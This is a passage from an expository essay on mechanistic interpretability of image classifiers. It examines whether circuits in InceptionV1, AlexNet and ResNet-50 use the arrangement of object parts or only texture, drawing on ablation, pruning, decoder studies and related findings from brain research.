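A real head gives the same result with either mechanism, but a scrambled head, with some parts facing each way, activates the jumble detector most and does not activate the combined neuron. In a footnote, however, Olah and colleagues add that eyes, fur and other parts also influence the later head detectors through more direct pathways that bypass the left and right neurons. The real network may therefore contain both the orderly circuit and something like a jumble detector, and we can't tell from the weights they show which contributes more.

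The car detector is in mixed4c, three layers after the curve detectors. It responds to windows in the upper part of its window of the image and wheels in the lower part. By the general formula, its receptive field can be up to

$$r = 91 + 2\cdot 8 + 3\cdot(4\cdot 16) = 299$$

pixels wide, where 91 is the figure for the curve neurons, the next term comes from a pooling layer and the last from three layers with filters up to 5 × 5. That is wider than the photograph. However, the car neuron's own filter covers at most five positions in each direction, 16 pixels apart, so it compares features whose centres are no more than 64 pixels apart. This is about half the width of an average-sized ImageNet object, and close to the medium-sized arrangements that Farahat and colleagues found to matter.

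In the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, an example of superposition. This makes the circuit hard to trace to the output, because removing one of those neurons would affect the detection of dogs as well as cars.

Other circuits in the middle layers also depend on position. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe mirrored pairs of neurons that respond to a person beside an animal in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*. Human detectors excite such a neuron on one side of its window and inhibit it on the other, while dog detectors inhibit it on the side where human detectors excite it. Olah and colleagues found that mirrored pairs are common in these layers, including pairs for dog snouts and S-shaped curves.

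### The reply to the texture-only view

Olah and colleagues wrote partly in response to the belief that networks detect nothing beyond texture. They note that many of the sceptical papers are more nuanced than the press coverage of them. They attribute part of the disagreement to a lack of clear language for distinguishing an object detector from a texture detector whose responses happen to correlate with an object. A neuron for fur and a neuron for a dog's body would fire on many of the same photographs, so a researcher can't tell from those photographs alone which one they have found.

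Neuron 409 of the layer mixed4b fires for dog heads, but Olah asks whether it might be a snout detector with a large receptive field, or a detector for fur that grows only on heads. Feature visualisation produced a snout, eyes and fur in an overall structure, so he concludes that the neuron is closer to a head detector. The visualisation is good evidence that the neuron responds to more than fur, but weaker evidence that it responds to the layout of the parts, since according to *Zoom In* the geometry in its own visualisation of a dog-head detector is impossible.

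The weights are better evidence, because they specify where each part has to be. A filter with positive weights for windows at the top and wheels at the bottom detects an arrangement of parts rather than a texture. The circuits therefore refute the claim that InceptionV1 detects only texture, but they are a small selection from the network. According to Olah, the group understood about 3,000 of its roughly 10,000 neurons well, with the best coverage in the early layers, whereas the object circuits are in later layers. It's also possible that only a few neurons use arrangement, and most of the class evidence could come from the many that don't.

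### Removing a detector

Researchers can test whether the output uses a neuron by removing it and seeing which answers change, a method called ablation. Olah reports that removing InceptionV1's detector for a right-facing head and neck caused the network to misclassify animals facing right.

This connects an object circuit to the network's final answers. The errors also fit the proposed explanation, since removing a detector for an unordered jumble of parts should impair recognition of animals facing either way. But Olah gives no numbers, so the share of right-facing animals affected is unknown, as is the effect of removing other neurons of similar influence. It would also help to know the wrong answers, because mistaking one breed for another would mean something different from no longer recognising a dog.

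Even a large effect limited to one direction would not prove that the network needs the head and neck in the right arrangement. A neuron that responded only to right-pointing snouts could produce the same errors using local features alone, because a snout's outline differs depending on which way it points. A more specific test would keep the neuron but replace every weight in each of its filters with that filter's average. The neuron would still respond to heads and necks, but no longer to their relative positions, so any resulting errors would show how much the output depends on those positions.

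### Sparse circuits for whole categories

The published car circuit shows only a few connections. In *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) ask what justifies choosing these connections and how much of the neuron's behaviour they preserve. They also note that explaining a car detector by its wheel and window detectors leaves those detectors unexplained.

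A program can automate the choice of which filters to keep in a circuit. It estimates how much each small filter between two feature maps contributes to a chosen neuron by multiplying the filter's output by the gradient, which measures how strongly the neuron responds to small changes in that output. It then deletes the lowest-scoring filters without retraining the rest. For one neuron in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, 13 of 12,864 filters were enough to produce responses that correlated closely with the original ones across 2,000 images. Other neurons lost much of their original behaviour under heavy pruning.

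In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extend the method from single neurons to AlexNet's 1,000 output classes. They prune the network's connections to get a circuit for one class, then replace the full network's score for that class with the circuit's score, leaving the other 999 scores unchanged. Their measure, circuit substitution accuracy, is the share of the class's images that the network still recognises minus its false-alarm rate. If it recognises 70% of the tabbies and labels 5% of other images "tabby", the accuracy is 65%.

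With roughly half of the connections remaining, the circuits scored an average of 47.5% on new images, compared with 52.3% for the full network. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks*, an abstract by Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle (2025), reports much smaller circuits, with a median of 5% of the connections being enough for 85% of the original score. The two analyses kept different shares of the original accuracy, and the number of connections a class needs evidently depends heavily on the procedure.

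In the second analysis, pruning at first improved the score, which peaked at a median of 188% of the full network's value with a median of 13.3% of the connections left. Andrade and colleagues suggest that the full network uses inhibition to settle competition between pathways. If pruning mainly removes inhibitory connections, it could also make the network less sensitive to arrangement. In the dog-head circuit, for example, inhibition keeps the left and right cases separate, so a pruned version might accept the jumbled arrangement that the full circuit rejects.

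Neither abstract reports a test of whether the circuits depend on how features are arranged. Both measure accuracy on ordinary photographs, where local features and their arrangement usually indicate the same class. A bag-of-features model could also have sparse circuits for its classes, since a few kinds of patch may be enough to identify a tabby. The overlap between circuits, which ranged from under 1% to over 99%, doesn't show whether they depend on arrangement either. Andrade and Konkle found that most pairs of classes had very similar circuits. Running the pruned circuits on object anagrams or shuffled photographs would be more informative.

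*Seeing Through Circuits* (Žukowska et al., 2026), a recent study of vision transformers, has a similar gap. It cuts the object out of a photograph and fills the hole with plausible background. It then runs the network on this altered image but gives the connections in a proposed circuit their values from the original. If the network gives the correct answer again, those connections carry enough information about the object to restore it. But the altered image has lost both the object's local features and their arrangement, so the test can't separate the two. An altered image with the same parts rearranged would isolate arrangement.

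*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* measures a circuit's faithfulness (how well it accounts for the network's behaviour) and completeness (whether the behaviour needs the circuit). The paper raises the concern that both measures depend only on final performance, so a circuit can score well without matching the network's internal computation.

Doshi and colleagues come closer to the required test because they combine an intervention with object anagrams. In vision transformers that do well on anagrams, removing the influence of surrounding patches in the middle layers made their anagram scores collapse. No comparable experiment appears to exist for the dog-head or car circuit. ResNet-50, another convolutional network trained on ImageNet labels, fails most anagram pairs, so any such circuits it has are not enough to solve them.

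### Information in a layer and information the output uses

Researchers often study a layer by training a decoder, a small extra model that predicts some property of the image from the layer's values. A successful decoder shows that the layer contains information about that property, but not that the network's output depends on it.

For a linear decoder, the difference is easy to write down. Let $z$ be the values in the last layer before the output, $w_c$ the network's weights for class $c$, and $v$ the decoder's weights. If some change to the image alters the values by $\Delta z$, then

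$$\text{change in decoder score} = v \cdot \Delta z, \qquad \text{change in logit} = w_c \cdot \Delta z$$

The researcher trains the decoder's weights $v$ to make its output informative, whereas the network's training set $w_c$ to classify images. Suppose a layer has two values, one for the amount of fur and one that is 1 if the ears are above the eyes and −1 if they are below. A decoder with weights (0, 1) recovers the arrangement perfectly. If the network's weights for "cat" are (3, 0), moving the ears from above the eyes to below them changes the decoder's answer but not the "cat" logit.

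Hermann, Chen and Kornblith used a decoder of this kind, a linear classifier, to recover two thirds of the shapes from ResNet-50's last convolutional layer, even though the network's own output mostly matched the texture.

### Counting shape neurons and recovering silhouettes

Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Shape or Texture*, tried to measure how much of a layer represents each cue. They gave photographs new textures by style transfer and made two kinds of image pair. One kind shows the same photograph with two textures, so the pair shares its shapes. The other shows different objects with the same texture. If a neuron's values correlate across the first kind of pair, it carries information about shape, and if they correlate across the second, about texture. Islam and colleagues added up the correlations and converted the totals into estimated numbers of neurons, out of 2,048 in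 the last convolutional stage:

| Network | Training images | Shape neurons | Texture neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | ImageNet | 276 | 841 |
| BagNet-33 | ImageNet | 284 | 825 |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 349 | 692 |
| ResNet-152 | ImageNet | 371 | 661 |
| ResNet-50 | Stylized-ImageNet | 536 | 477 |

The ranking of the networks is plausible, since the estimated number of shape neurons rises with the receptive field and with training on stylised images. But BagNet-9 has almost four fifths as many shape neurons as ResNet-50, even though each of its features comes from a patch only 9 pixels wide. The method must therefore count local contours as shape, or assign some neurons to shape whatever the network.

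In a second experiment, they froze a ResNet-50 and trained a small decoder to predict the object's silhouette, defined as the set of pixels that belong to any object. Another decoder predicted the class of each pixel. The score is the area where the predicted and true regions overlap, divided by the area that the two cover together, and averaged over the classes:

| ResNet-50 | Silhouette | Class of each pixel |
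|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 58.0% | 6.0% |
| Frozen, trained on ImageNet | 79.8% | 61.6% |
| Trained together with the decoder | 82.2% | 68.1% |

The decoder recovered silhouettes from the ImageNet network almost as well as from a network trained for that purpose. After 10 of 90 passes through the training data, the silhouette score had already reached 97% of its final value, while the score for predicting each pixel's class had reached 88%.

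However, the decoder can produce a good silhouette without a representation of the whole object. The last convolutional layer still has a grid of positions, and the decoder can classify each one as object or background from its features. Correct local classifications can trace the back of a cat without any neuron that represents the cat's overall shape.

Much of the information also depended on texture. On stylised images, the ImageNet network scored only 45.7% for silhouettes and 8.5% for pixel classes, while a ResNet-50 trained on stylised images scored 60.3% and 26.4%. Even with this second network, the decoder could often find an object's outline but not correctly label the pixels inside it. In one example, the network classified an image as a bird, but the decoder could recover only part of the bird's silhouette.

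Islam and colleagues then kept only the neurons most specific to one cue, set the others to zero, and trained new decoders. The texture neurons gave better results than the shape neurons for the ImageNet network, while the reverse was true for the network trained on stylised images. They interpret this as evidence that the two networks rely on different neurons. However, the scores come from new decoders that predict regions, not from each network's own classification layer. Removing the same neurons and measuring the original network's ImageNet accuracy would test reliance more directly.

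### When two cues predict the same label

In ImageNet, a tabby's fur and the arrangement of its parts usually point to the same label. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, studied what networks learn in such cases, using artificial images that combined ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to name one of these properties and used linear decoders to look for all three.

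When images showed large letters made of small ones, a decoder could identify either the large or the small letter from the last convolutional layer of an untrained AlexNet more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% by chance. A decoder's success therefore may not reflect anything the network has learned. Training a network to name one property made that property easier to decode and the others harder, though the others stayed above chance.

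When two properties predicted the label equally well, the networks represented colour much more strongly than shape, and shape much more strongly than texture. Decoding accuracy on the untrained networks had followed the same order. In AlexNet, training sometimes made the less strongly represented property harder to decode, even though it predicted the label perfectly.

A further experiment by Hermann and Lampinen measured whether a network used cues, as well as whether they could be decoded from it. The network was small and had no convolutions, and its inputs were strings of 32 ones and zeros. The first half of each string held an easy cue, which a single linear layer could extract, and the second half held a hard cue, which required combining values nonlinearly. The hard cue matched the label 90% of the time. To measure the use of one cue, they tested the network on strings in which the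 other cue was uninformative.

When the simple cue matched the label 80% of the time, the network already relied on it more than on the hard cue, which predicted the label more accurately. The decoders could recover the simple cue fairly well even when it did not help predict the label, but they could recover the hard cue reliably only when the network was using it. Successfully decoding the simple cue is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

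Global arrangement might be a harder cue than local features in ImageNet, which would explain why a network could neglect arrangement even where it is reliable. The experiments do not establish this, because the artificial shapes could be identified from local contours and the networks preferred shape to texture, unlike most networks trained on ImageNet. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) continued this work with similar images and found that the strength of a feature's representation also depends on how complex the feature is and when the network learned it. This is another reason not to treat the strength of a representation as a measure of its use.

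### From representation to decision in the brain

People are sensitive to how features are arranged, but parts of their visual system may represent objects much like textures. In *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022) showed people a photograph of an object among synthetic images with similar features in scrambled positions. They could easily pick out the real object, but models based on scans of brain regions that respond to particular categories could not, nor could networks trained on ImageNet.

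The scans did contain information about the natural arrangement. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted the responses differently for each image, the result became more selective for that arrangement. In his thesis, *Texture and object representation for human visual perception* (2022), Jagadeesh concludes that visual cortex supplies a set of complex features, which attention and the current task then select and combine.

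Recordings from monkeys partly support this view. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* describes responses in inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, to new objects that varied independently in shape and texture. The responses contained information about both, but they grouped images more by texture than by shape, and this bias was about as strong as in neural networks. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, used computer-generated images to find what excites individual neurons. Many neurons in posterior inferior temporal cortex responded to local motifs that textures and objects share, not to templates of whole objects.

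Coggan, Watson and colleagues (2022) report contrary evidence in *The representation of shape and texture in category‐selective regions of ventral‐temporal cortex*. They changed the texture of faces and houses while preserving their overall spatial form. In two human brain regions that respond selectively to faces and places, form predicted the pattern of activity but texture did not. A second experiment, using a different method, found sensitivity to both.

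If Jagadeesh and Gardner are right, a texture-like representation does not imply a texture-based decision, because later processing can recover the arrangement of features. A standard ResNet-50 has less scope for this than a person does. The averaging and weighted sums after its last convolutional layer can't compare the position of a cat's ears with that of its eyes. For arrangement to affect the output, the feature values must already encode it before the averaging, and the class weights must use it.
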